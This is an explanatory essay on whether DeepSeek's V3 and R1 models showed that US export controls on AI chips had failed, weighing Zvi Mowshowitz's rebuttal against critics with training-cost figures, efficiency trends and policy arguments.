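# Did DeepSeek Prove That Export Controls Failed? Zvi Mowshowitz's Rebuttal

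## What did DeepSeek release, and why did people say that export controls had failed?

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company. In December 2024 it released a language model called V3, and in January 2025 it released a second model, R1, built on V3. Both came close to the best American models on sale at the time and cost far less to use. By then the United States had spent more than two years trying to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China, and many commentators concluded that the policy had failed. Zvi Mowshowitz, an American who writes a newsletter on AI, disagreed. He thought DeepSeek was short of chips and would have got further with more of them, so the United States should keep its export controls.

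### Chips, compute and the export controls

To train a language model, a developer repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which goes fastest on chips that perform thousands of multiplications at once. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips. Developers link thousands of them together to train a large model, and the chips spend part of their time passing results to one another.

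Compute is the computing power used to train a model. It depends on how many chips a developer has, how good they are and how long they run. Engineers measure it in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. A company also needs compute for inference, which means running the finished model to answer users.

Restricting chips is one of the few ways a government can slow a rival's AI. Methods spread through published papers and engineers change employers, but the best chips come from a handful of companies that depend on American designs or American machinery. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department therefore issued rules that stopped companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence. The rules also covered chipmaking equipment, so that China could not simply produce its own. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*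 (2025), which is critical of the policy, describes its purpose as impeding China's progress in AI. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic and a supporter of the controls, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they serve to keep democratic nations at the front of the field.

The 2022 export rules covered a chip only if it crossed two thresholds, one for how fast it did arithmetic and one for how fast it exchanged data with other chips, set at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H100 crossed both. Nvidia then made a version for Chinese customers, the H800, which did AI arithmetic about as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. Chinese companies could therefore buy it legally for part of 2023.

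In October 2023 the department dropped the data-exchange threshold and began judging chips mainly by their arithmetic performance, which put the H800 off limits too. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had much lower arithmetic performance, and Chinese companies could still buy it in January 2025. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek: What the Headlines Miss*, count October 2023 as the start of real restrictions on AI chips. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) says DeepSeek used gaps and lags in the rules.

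The outgoing Biden administration tightened the controls twice more. In December 2024 it extended them to the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and a week before R1 appeared it announced a "diffusion" rule that limited how many advanced chips most other countries could import.

### V3 and R1

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses mathematical models to trade and had bought AI chips for its own work. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded the fund, started DeepSeek in 2023 and runs it. The company publishes its models with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them on their own machines. It also describes its methods in unusual detail.

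V3 is a "mixture of experts", which means that much of the network is divided into many small sub-networks and the model uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which reduces the computation needed to train and run it. The company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Its engineers wrote software that let the chips keep calculating while they exchanged data, which avoided much of the delay that communication between chips causes. The whole run took 2.788 million GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, it cost $5.576 million, excluding all earlier research and experiments.

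DeepSeek compared V3 with its two most obvious American rivals, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The figures below are percentages from the company's own tests.

| Test | V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general academic knowledge) | 88.5 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.2 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
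| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
| SimpleQA (recall of facts, in English) | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 |

V3 was well ahead in mathematics, behind Claude on science and practical programming, and a long way behind GPT-4o in recalling facts. Outside testers were less enthusiastic. *DeepSeek v3* (Mowshowitz, 2024) collected their reports in the days after the release. On one user's test of 10,000 short instruction-following prompts, V3 scored 51.7%, GPT-4o 52% and Claude 64.9%. On AidanBench, a private test that rewards varied and coherent answers, V3 ranked 22nd. Mowshowitz concluded that V3 was plausibly on the level of GPT-4o and not as good as Claude. Nobody disputed that V3 was much cheaper. DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens, while Anthropic charged $3 and $15 for Claude.

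R1, which came out on 20 January 2025, is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI had shown the first prominent model of this kind, o1, only four months earlier. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how the company built R1 from V3. In a trial version, R1-Zero, nobody showed the model how to reason. It attempted each question 16 times, and the training program checked the final answers by fixed rules and adjusted the model towards the attempts that scored better than the group's average. During training, its score on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew longer, but they were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For R1 itself, the engineers first trained the model on several thousand examples of readable reasoning, then added further rounds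 of training, some on ordinary tasks such as writing.

Accounts differed on how close R1 came to o1. DeepSeek claimed comparable performance on reasoning tasks, and Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, called it the first model to match o1 publicly. Mowshowitz (2025), in *On DeepSeek's r1*, rated it "a notch below" o1. He also reported a planning test on which R1 did about as well as o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, at one twenty-first of the cost. The gap in list prices was wider. R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while o1 cost $15 and $60. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought, but users could read R1's, and could do so for free in DeepSeek's own app.

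### The last week of January 2025

DeepSeek's app brought its work to the public's attention. Investors had hardly reacted to V3 in December, or to R1 when it first came out. TheWrap's *DeepSeek Surges on App Store* reported that the app overtook ChatGPT over the weekend of 25 and 26 January to become the most popular app in Apple's US store. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping more than $500 billion off its value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. The shares rose 8.8% on Tuesday, recovering a little over two-fifths of the fall.

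The usual explanation for the fall in Nvidia's share price was that DeepSeek had trained good models on few chips, which showed that everybody else would need fewer. Some people who followed AI closely thought this made no sense, since using chips more efficiently could just as well raise demand for them. A few suspected instead that someone had traded on advance knowledge of President Trump's threat to put tariffs on chips from Taiwan, where Nvidia has its chips made. News of the threat came out late on Monday. Mowshowitz (2025), in *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday*, thought this unlikely, because investors already knew something of the threat and Nvidia's share price did not move when it was announced. That leaves DeepSeek as the most likely cause, but the fall reflects what investors believed that day, and many of them had only just heard of the company.

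404 Media's *DeepSeek Mania Shakes AI Industry to Its Core* quoted the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had called the release "AI's Sputnik moment". The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, during the Cold War. This alarmed Americans who had assumed that their country was ahead, and the United States responded with a costly space programme. Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry.

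### Three claims

Much of the commentary ran together three claims that need separate evidence.

People claimed that a frontier model, one near the best available, now costs about six million dollars to make. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) describes how the reported $5.6 million cost of a GPT-4-level model challenged assumptions about the resources needed to build one. Popular retellings often turned this figure into the cost of R1, or of everything DeepSeek had done.

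Some people went further and claimed that large amounts of computing power no longer mattered much, and that the American companies' strategy of building ever larger models and data centres was a mistake. Malik (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek and the not so Sputnik moment* that DeepSeek had shown that others could match the best models with much less computing power and money. The journalist Karen Hao argued that relentless scaling was "far from the best" way to develop AI.

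The weaker claim was that the export controls had failed, because a Chinese company had produced a model nearly as good as the best despite them. The stronger claim was that they had backfired, because scarcity had forced Chinese engineers to learn to do more with less. Brookings made the stronger claim on 29 January, suggesting that the controls might be speeding up the progress they were meant to slow.

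The popular argument was that if a good model costs only six million dollars, then a few chips are enough, and so it is pointless to withhold the rest. Neither step follows automatically. A developer may train one good model cheaply and still get a much better one from ten times the compute, and a shortage of chips may hold back even a company that is doing well.

### Mowshowitz and his five posts

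Mowshowitz follows AI news closely. He believes that AI systems more capable than people could kill everyone, and that nobody can undo the release of a dangerous model's weights. He also wants the United States to negotiate with China about these risks. He fears an AI race, so his support for the chip controls does not come from enthusiasm for one. He disclosed that he held Nvidia shares and bought more on the day their price fell. If anything, this gave him a financial reason to oppose the controls, which reduced Nvidia's sales.

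Mowshowitz's post on V3 appeared on 31 December 2024, almost four weeks before the panic, and already contained the core of his case. He wrote that lack of compute had clearly been an important constraint on DeepSeek, which had to work with a limited supply of H800s. He granted that the shortage had made its engineers better at saving compute, but still took this as an argument for strong export controls. He also admitted that the model had exceeded expectations and that governments would find it much harder to regulate AI if a few million dollars could buy this much capability.

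"On DeepSeek's r1" followed in the week of R1's release. It is mostly a review of the model and barely discusses chip policy, but it adds two judgements that the later posts rely on. The first is that DeepSeek was "strongly compute limited". Mowshowitz saw no clear reason why the same techniques with more compute would not have produced a stronger model, though he would not guess how much stronger. The second is that the American lead was, he thought, now a good deal smaller than before. He disagreed when the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks wrote that China had "roughly caught up", and added that V3 had been a bigger surprise than R1.

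Mowshowitz wrote "Panic at the App Store" on Monday 27 January, while the market was falling, and told readers to calm down about the six-million-dollar figure. He believed that the final training run had cost about what DeepSeek reported, but that the full cost of getting there was orders of magnitude higher. Alexandr Wang of the American data company Scale AI had spread a rumour that DeepSeek secretly held about 50,000 H100s, which Mowshowitz doubted for lack of evidence. He argued that even a company with smuggled chips was still short of compute. He thought that dropping the controls would be foolish and did not expect Washington to do it.

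Two days later, in "Lemon, It's Wednesday", Mowshowitz sounded less sure of that. He now thought the country was close to making two opposite mistakes, racing recklessly to build superhuman AI before China does and surrendering its advantage in chips. He cited Liang, who had said in November that access to chips was what limited DeepSeek, and urged the government not to remove or weaken the controls. The post also has his fullest answer to the claim about compute. He argued that DeepSeek had found ways to get more out of each chip, but that American companies would copy them and had many more chips to use them on.

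"Don't Panic", published at the end of the same week, addressed a new accusation from OpenAI and members of the Trump administration that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. Mowshowitz thought it was wrong to describe R1 mainly as a product of distillation. He preferred to call DeepSeek a fast follower, a company that reproduces what others have shown to be possible, which is much easier than doing it first. He also discussed Amodei's essay, which had since come out. He agreed with Amodei that DeepSeek's models were no argument against the controls, and even called them evidence that the controls were working. But he was alarmed that the head of a company founded on concern for safety was calling on America to race ahead.

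## Did DeepSeek show that compute no longer matters?

Most people who thought compute no longer mattered relied on one number, the $5.576 million that DeepSeek gave as the cost of training V3. DeepSeek probably reported it honestly, but it covers a single training run, and many people took it for the cost of building a frontier model from scratch.

### What the $5.576 million covers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* divides the training run into three stages. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or 2.664 million for all 14.8 trillion. Training the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000. Post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant, took only 5,000. The total is 2.788 million GPU-hours, which at $2 per GPU-hour gives the $5.576 million figure.

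The obvious comparison was with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released with open weights five months earlier. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted on the developer Simon Willison's weblog (2024), pointed out that V3 looked stronger and had used about one-eleventh of the compute. Willison reported that Llama took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train, which would have cost about $62 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

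Most of the saving comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design. Both companies trained on about 15 trillion tokens, but Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, while V3 uses 37 billion, about one-eleventh as many. This design also requires the chips to exchange far more data. Without DeepSeek's communication software, they would have spent much of the time saved on computation waiting for that data.

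Some people suspected DeepSeek of understating V3's training cost, but a rough calculation supports its figure. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, so V3 needed 6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A similar calculation in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), which uses slightly less training text, gives 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. V3 therefore cost about what a model of its size should cost. The formula does not predict how good a model will be, so this check doesn't show whether V3 was surprisingly good for its price.

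The earlier research that DeepSeek left out of the figure includes "ablation" experiments, in which engineers remove or change one part of a model to see what difference it makes. The figure also excludes salaries and data collection. V3 learned some of its reasoning from an early model in the R1 series, and the cost table omits that model's training. In *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, published on Interconnects, the researcher Nathan Lambert warned readers not to judge the cost of frontier models by the final training run. He counted 139 technical authors on DeepSeek's report and thought that running the company for a year cost nearer $500 million, perhaps more than a billion.

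DeepSeek also needed a cluster before it could train anything. At $25,000 a chip, the price one engineer quoted for an H100 that week, 2,048 chips would cost about $51 million. The $5.576 million already covers part of this, because rental prices include a share of the purchase price. A company that could rent an equally good cluster for two months would not need to spend the $51 million. But DeepSeek had tuned its hardware and software to each other, so a rented cluster might not have worked as well.

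On 31 December, Mowshowitz called the number fair if one counted only compute, as was usual, and he thought $2 an hour was if anything too high. Four weeks later, people were quoting the number as the full cost of R1. In his post of 29 January, Mowshowitz called this use "highly bogus" and said it left out the cluster, the engineers, the data and the step from V3 to R1. His estimate for the run itself had not changed. He said that Americans had mostly misled themselves, and he did not think the number was a Chinese deception.

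The figure of roughly $6 million for V3 left out the cost of the step from V3 to R1, which turned out to be small. DeepSeek did not publish that cost in January. Mowshowitz passed on an estimate by Anthropic's model Claude of $2 million to $3 million, which he considered reasonable. In September 2025 *Nature* published a revised account of the work by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported from the supplementary material that the step had cost $294,000.

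The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* breaks down the training cost. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800s for about 198 hours, which is 101,000 GPU-hours. R1 itself took about 80 hours on the same chips, or 41,000 GPU-hours, and producing training examples took another 5,000. The total of 147,000 GPU-hours, at $2 each, comes to $294,000. Claude's estimate was seven to ten times too high, and adding R1 to the bill raises it by about 5%. This figure also leaves out the engineers' earlier work testing the method on a smaller model, using older A100 chips.

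### Was V3 cheaper than anyone should have expected?

Amodei argued that people had reason to expect so good a model for as little as $5.576 million. Without such a reason, the figure could have been a sign that something had changed, even allowing for its limits.

Amodei started from scaling laws, the observation that models improve smoothly as developers train them with more compute. In his made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. Better methods lower the cost of reaching each level. If a new idea doubles efficiency, a developer can reach 40% for $5 million instead of $10 million. Labs find many small improvements and a few large ones. He guessed that these improvements together now cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of about four each year.

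Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before Amodei wrote. If costs fell fourfold per year, an equally good model should by then have cost three to four times less. Amodei estimated that V3 was worse than Sonnet by about a factor of two on the curve, meaning a leading lab could have matched V3 with half the compute. Together, these factors imply that a model as good as V3 should have cost six to eight times less than Sonnet, and Amodei used eight. He revealed that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, V3 was about four to nine times cheaper, roughly in line with the trend.

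Much of this rests on Amodei's judgement. He offered the fourfold rate as a guess and called it rough in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. He assumed the factor of two, which he thought was generous to DeepSeek. Anthropic has not published Sonnet's exact cost. Amodei also runs one of DeepSeek's competitors and wanted tighter export controls, so he had reasons to find V3 unremarkable.

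Researchers have measured the yearly rate in different ways. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computation needed to classify images as well as AlexNet, a system from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, or rose by a factor of 1.68 a year. Amodei cited this rate but thought that progress had since become much faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed many tests on a single scale of difficulty to compare models that had never taken the same test. It estimated a gain of about sixfold a year, higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

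The table shows how much cheaper V3 should have been than a year-old American model at each rate, depending on how good you think V3 was.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | If V3 was equally good | If V3 was a factor of two behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68x (Hernandez and Brown) | 1.7x cheaper | 3.4x cheaper |
| 4x (Amodei) | 4x cheaper | 8x cheaper |
| 6x (Ho and colleagues) | 6x cheaper | 12x cheaper |

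The slowest rate, at which V3 would be a clear leap, describes image recognition in the 2010s. At the faster rates, V3 looks ordinary unless it was fully as good as Sonnet and Sonnet cost close to $50 million. Outside testers mostly found V3 weaker than Sonnet, so Amodei has the stronger argument, but his inputs are too imprecise to rule out that DeepSeek was somewhat ahead of the trend.

### The same methods with more chips

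Mowshowitz mainly argues that the same methods produce a better model when a lab runs them on more chips, which would be true even if DeepSeek had made an extraordinary leap in efficiency. He quoted Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who explained that better algorithms improve the performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and that adding compute improves it further.

Amodei's hypothetical numbers can illustrate this. Suppose a small lab has 2,000 chips and a large one has 20,000. In the same amount of time, the small lab can train a $10 million model that solves 40% of the tasks, and the large lab can train a $100 million model that solves 60%. Then someone publishes a method that makes training ten times as efficient, and both labs adopt it. The small lab can now train the equivalent of the old $100 million model, which solves 60% of the tasks, while the large lab can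 train the equivalent of a $1 billion model, which solves 80%.

More generally, a lab that spends C million dollars, after efficiency has improved by a factor of e, scores

20 + 20 × log₁₀(e × C).

The difference between the two labs' scores is 20 × log₁₀ of the ratio of their budgets. The factor e cancels out, so the lab with ten times the chips stays 20 points ahead no matter how good the shared method is.

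In practice, labs would not gain equally from each other's methods. DeepSeek published its methods in detail while OpenAI and Anthropic kept most of theirs secret, so the American labs could learn more from DeepSeek than it could from them. But Mowshowitz noticed in December that DeepSeek had fitted V3 closely to one cluster, and a lab with different hardware might benefit less from the same techniques.

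The example also assumes that the curve keeps rising, and Mowshowitz was less sure of this than his later posts suggest. After reading R1's chains of thought, he wrote that he now leaned towards thinking the method would not go very far on compute alone. R1 seemed to him to reason like an ordinary person who was fast and knew a great deal, with no hint of a level beyond that. One commentator claimed that DeepSeek could match o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model, within a month if it had the chips. Mowshowitz thought this unsafe to assume. He expected the company to use extra chips to look for a better recipe, which would take longer. A week later he wrote without qualification that more compute would have brought better results. This is compatible with his earlier doubts, since the improvement could have been small.

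Mowshowitz's description of DeepSeek as a fast follower relies on the idea that following takes less compute than leading. A leader has to run all the experiments that fail, while a follower, as DeepSeek was after o1, knows from the start that a solution exists. Mowshowitz quoted an estimate that followers need a tenth of the leader's compute, though this was a rule of thumb that nobody had measured. The description is a little unfair to DeepSeek. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that DeepSeek's researchers had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1, and Mowshowitz himself regarded the company as a pioneer in saving compute. Still, if following takes that much less compute, a company can stay close behind the leaders with few chips but need many more to overtake them.

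Labs also need chips for inference, and Mowshowitz expected cheaper inference to increase the demand for them. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. If each answer takes a tenth of the computation, demand for chips rises only if people ask for more than ten times as many answers. Mowshowitz accepted that demand could fall if AI were near its limits and useful only for a fixed set of tasks, but he believed neither was true.

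Early signs supported Mowshowitz. DeepSeek's free service slowed down within days of becoming popular. The company blamed a malicious attack, but Mowshowitz thought the cause might be too many users. Morgan Stanley asked around the industry and heard that nobody was changing plans to buy chips. Reasoning models also use more compute per answer than older models because they write more text. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the mathematics examples in R1's training data averaged about 6,100 tokens, while general examples such as writing tasks averaged about 1,400.

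### The case for caring less about compute

Karen Hao, the journalist who criticised relentless scaling, also thought the argument for it had always rested more on business than on science. Her view is hard to defend as an account of how DeepSeek succeeded. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg replied that V3 was among the largest models by number of parameters and had trained on an enormous amount of text, so DeepSeek had scaled up too, only more efficiently. Hao's view is more persuasive as advice on where to spend additional money. On Amodei's curve, every further 20 points costs ten times as much as the last 20, whereas a good idea can bring the same improvement for the price of finding it. If such ideas are common, a company that puts nearly everything into larger data centres is spending its money badly.

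Jeffrey Emanuel, who had set out an investment case against Nvidia, concluded that the whole industry had bought far more compute than it needed. Companies had ordered chips based on what training and inference cost at the time. If both now cost a fraction of that, they might have too many chips until demand caught up. An extra chip can improve a model and still not be worth its price, so scaling laws can't be used to decide whether Emanuel was right. Mowshowitz rejected his conclusion because he expected AI to become far more capable and people to want far more of it. They disagreed mainly about the future of AI, and DeepSeek's training costs provided little evidence about that.

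A more serious difficulty for Mowshowitz is that a lab may not need to lead to matter. Suppose that, in the example of the two labs, a model that scores 60% is good enough to help someone make a biological weapon. Before the new method, only the large lab could build such a model. Afterwards the small lab can too, and the large lab's 80% model does not change that. At Amodei's rate, a capability that costs $100 million to train today will cost about $6 million in two years and $1.6 million in three. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, it will cost less than $500,000 in three years.

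Mowshowitz did not dispute this, and it worried him more than it did most of his opponents. He wrote in the R1 post that anyone with a good base model could now turn it into a reasoning model cheaply, and that many organisations could afford to. He was assuming a cost of a few million dollars, so DeepSeek's later figure of $294,000 strengthens his point. He still thought governments could usefully single out the most capable models by how much compute went into them, since more compute would keep producing better models.

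A large lab's extra chips therefore give it a head start. If two labs share the same methods and one has ten times the compute, the smaller lab reaches each capability once efficiency has improved tenfold. That takes about 20 months at Amodei's rate and about 15 months at the sixfold rate. The large lab can use that time to study what its model can do and prepare defences, but it cannot stop the smaller lab from reaching the same capabilities.

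### Using compute to find better methods

Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that a year of better methods helps a lab as much as six times the compute would, so Hao's emphasis on ideas seems reasonable. But this progress doesn't necessarily mean that labs will want fewer chips. Amodei expected them to put DeepSeek's savings into training runs costing billions of dollars, because a smarter model is worth so much more.

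Labs also need chips to find the better methods. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek and the American companies all had many more chips than they used to train their best-known models, and that they used the rest mainly for research. Engineers try many changes on small models, discard most of them and test the promising ones at a larger scale. DeepSeek tried R1's training on a model with 30 billion parameters before committing the full-sized one. The $5.576 million figure leaves out these experiments. A lab with more chips can run more experiments at once, which gives it a better chance of finding the improvements that make the final run cheap. Compute is therefore useful to a lab even if it never plans a larger training run, which fits what Mowshowitz expected DeepSeek to do with extra chips.

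## Did DeepSeek's success show that the controls had failed?

Even if compute matters as much as ever, the export controls could fail. Chinese companies might get enough chips anyway, or learn to manage with fewer. Critics made both arguments in January 2025.

### The critics' case

In his 29 January commentary for Brookings, John Villasenor thought the controls had two weaknesses even before DeepSeek's success. Smugglers sold restricted chips on a black market, and Chinese companies could rent chips in other countries. He argued that DeepSeek had exposed a more basic weakness, which is that scarcity encourages innovation. Companies that can always buy more chips have little reason to use them efficiently. DeepSeek's engineers could not buy more, so they looked for better ways to train. Villasenor was sure that China would eventually make its own leading-edge chips, and it would then have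 the efficient methods as well. He wanted the United States to stay ahead by investing at home and regulating lightly.

In *AI's Emerging Paradox* (2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Will Rinehart suggested that clever engineering might matter more than raw computing power in the long run. He worried that as cheap methods spread, countries with good engineers but few chips, such as Russia, Iran and Pakistan, might now be able to build advanced AI, which would make American control over chips less important. But he thought that going beyond the current frontier might still take enormous amounts of compute. He concluded that the United States needed more than export controls, but did not call for their repeal.

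Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, had a more mixed view of the controls than Rinehart's quotation from him suggests. Rinehart quoted him as saying one could argue that the chip ban had "actually backfired". But in a passage that Willison reproduced, Thompson wrote that DeepSeek's design choices made sense only for a company limited to H800s, and that with H100s it would probably have used a larger cluster and far fewer special optimisations. He therefore agreed with Villasenor about what had shaped DeepSeek's methods. The summary of his article on Stratechery calls the diffusion rule's motivation sensible but its precedent and side effects worrying.

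### Did scarcity help DeepSeek?

Mowshowitz saw the efficiency that the chip shortage had forced on DeepSeek as a reason to keep the controls, but he did not explain why in his post on V3. He probably reasoned that a company that gets more out of each chip loses more when it is denied extra ones.

Suppose the controls leave a Chinese company with 1/s of the chips it would otherwise have, and the shortage pushes its engineers to make training e times as efficient as it would otherwise be. The company then has e/s times the effective compute it would have had without the controls. The controls have helped it, as Villasenor's argument requires, only if e is greater than s. If it has a third of the chips, for instance, the controls have helped only if the shortage more than tripled its efficiency, on top of every improvement its engineers would have found anyway.

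Even then, if American rivals copied the company's published methods, the factor e would cancel out, as in the example of the two labs, and the American lead in effective compute would grow by a factor of s. This does not answer Rinehart's worry, though, because engineers in Iran and Pakistan can read the same papers.

Gregory Allen, who directs the AI centre at the Washington think tank CSIS, doubted that scarcity had caused much of DeepSeek's efficiency. In CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (March 2025), he pointed out that every leading lab was trying to use less compute to save money. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had cared intensely about efficient computing before the controls existed. If V3's cost was roughly on trend, there is also little extra efficiency for scarcity to explain.

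Mowshowitz's best evidence that the chip shortage hurt DeepSeek was a statement by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Mowshowitz dated the statement to November, but the interview it came from, by Lily Yu, first appeared in Chinese in July 2024. The earlier date makes the statement more credible, because Liang made it months before anyone was arguing about whether DeepSeek had discredited the controls. Still, almost any AI company would like more chips, and Liang did not say how much better his models would have been with them.

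People have used a figure from Liang to fill this gap. Heim and Huang reported him saying that his company needed twice the computing power for the same results, and had to double that again because it used training data less efficiently, for a total of four times as much. Allen read this figure as the penalty for using H800s instead of H100s, but it is a poor measure of how much the controls held DeepSeek back. At least one of the doublings concerns data, which depends more on a lab's methods than on its chips.

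Amodei also supported the controls, but unlike Mowshowitz, he denied that DeepSeek had far fewer resources than American companies, or that the controls were the main reason it had innovated. He relied on a report that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. He guessed that the major American companies had two or three times as many.

Amodei's illustrative scale adds 20 points to a model's score for ten times the compute, so two or three times the chips would add 6 to 10 points. At his rate of fourfold progress a year, DeepSeek could make up that difference in six to ten months. If his figures are right, DeepSeek's chip shortage was real but modest. Mowshowitz doubted the rumour that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, and if it had far fewer chips than Amodei believed, the shortage was much worse.

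### Had the controls had time to work?

Supporters also replied that it was too early to judge. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which it could buy legally until October 2023. On 27 January Mowshowitz quoted Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, who wrote that barely one new generation of chips had appeared since the controls began. Hammond was therefore not surprised that China had "caught up", and he expected the controls to open a real gap only in 2025 and 2026. Mowshowitz credited Tim Fist, another policy researcher, with the point that the government had since tightened the rules, so DeepSeek would find the next generation of chips harder to get. Hammond also believed that DeepSeek had trained on H100s, but Mowshowitz did not.

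The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* explains why the controls take time to work. A new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and ship. The limit on what China may buy stays fixed while American chips improve, so the gap between the chips available to each country grows every year. In the meantime, a Chinese company can make up for older chips with clever engineering or by paying for more electricity.

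Allen found out how Nvidia was able to sell the H800. Officials who wrote the 2022 rules expected Chinese customers to be left with the V100, a chip from 2017, because they assumed Nvidia would need years to design a chip that stayed below just one of the two thresholds. But Nvidia builds spare parts into its chips and can blow tiny fuses after manufacture to switch off faulty ones. It used these fuses to slow the data exchange on finished A100s, the generation before the H100, and sold them to China as A800s. The H800 needed only a minor redesign.

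Former officials told Allen that they had understood the problem by December 2022, but the government did not fix it until October 2023. Nvidia reported more than $9 billion in sales to China over roughly that year, though not all of it was for AI chips. DeepSeek also had a cluster of 10,000 A100s that predated the controls, and RAND suggested that some of the company's efficiency came from experience with that cluster.

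The controls could have barely begun to work and still have left DeepSeek short of chips, because they affected the number of chips sooner than their quality. The H800 was nearly as good as the H100, but DeepSeek could not legally buy more H800s after October 2023, and Liang was complaining nine months later. But if the controls had barely begun to work, DeepSeek's models are little evidence of whether they will.

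### Chinese chips and inference chips

Some critics feared that the controls would push China to make its own chips. Mowshowitz replied that China was already doing this as fast as it could and would not slow down if America sold it more chips. His view has some support. Allen testified to the House science committee in April 2025 that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had been producing fairly advanced chips since July 2021, more than a year before the Biden administration first restricted chipmaking equipment.

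But Mowshowitz's reply covers the Chinese government's plans better than the choices of Chinese customers. AI companies prefer Nvidia's chips partly because engineers know its software. Companies that cannot buy them have to turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, and their engineers then help improve Huawei's software. The policy analyst Dean Ball later told Congress that the chip controls threatened Nvidia's software advantage. In *Export Control Loopholes* (2025), he was more worried about gaps in the controls on chipmaking machines, which he said had helped China advance. ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025) went further and called the loss of the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease", though it accepted a ban on sales to the Chinese military.

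The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wanted the United States to supply its allies with inference chips as quickly as possible and to lift the controls on selling them to China. Mowshowitz agreed about the allies but not about China, because companies can use many of the same chips for both inference and training. Much of R1's training, for example, consisted of generating answers, which is inference, so chips that are good at inference can do that part of the work. His argument is weaker for pre-training, which depends more on fast arithmetic. Amodei described the H20 chip as less efficient for training but more efficient for generating text, and he wanted the government to ban it as well.

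Financial interests are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they cannot show that it is wrong. Palihapitiya acknowledged that he had a conflict of interest. Two days earlier, Mowshowitz had remarked sarcastically that the people urging repeal were mostly those who hoped to do the importing and exporting. Mowshowitz gave no count, and the remark does not fit the other critics well. Brookings disclosed that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were donors and said that they had not influenced Villasenor's article. Those companies buy Nvidia's chips. Allen pointed out that Nvidia could not make enough for everyone, so each chip sold to China would have meant one fewer for customers elsewhere, most of them American. By that reasoning, the donors gained from the controls, as did Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek.

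### What would count as failure?

Whether the controls failed depends on what the government wanted from them. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that America needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes the controls as a way to degrade China's AI capabilities over time rather than stop its progress at once. Some journalists had led readers to expect more. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) collects press reports that the restrictions had "hobbled" the Chinese chip industry. Readers of such reports could reasonably take a strong Chinese model as proof of failure.

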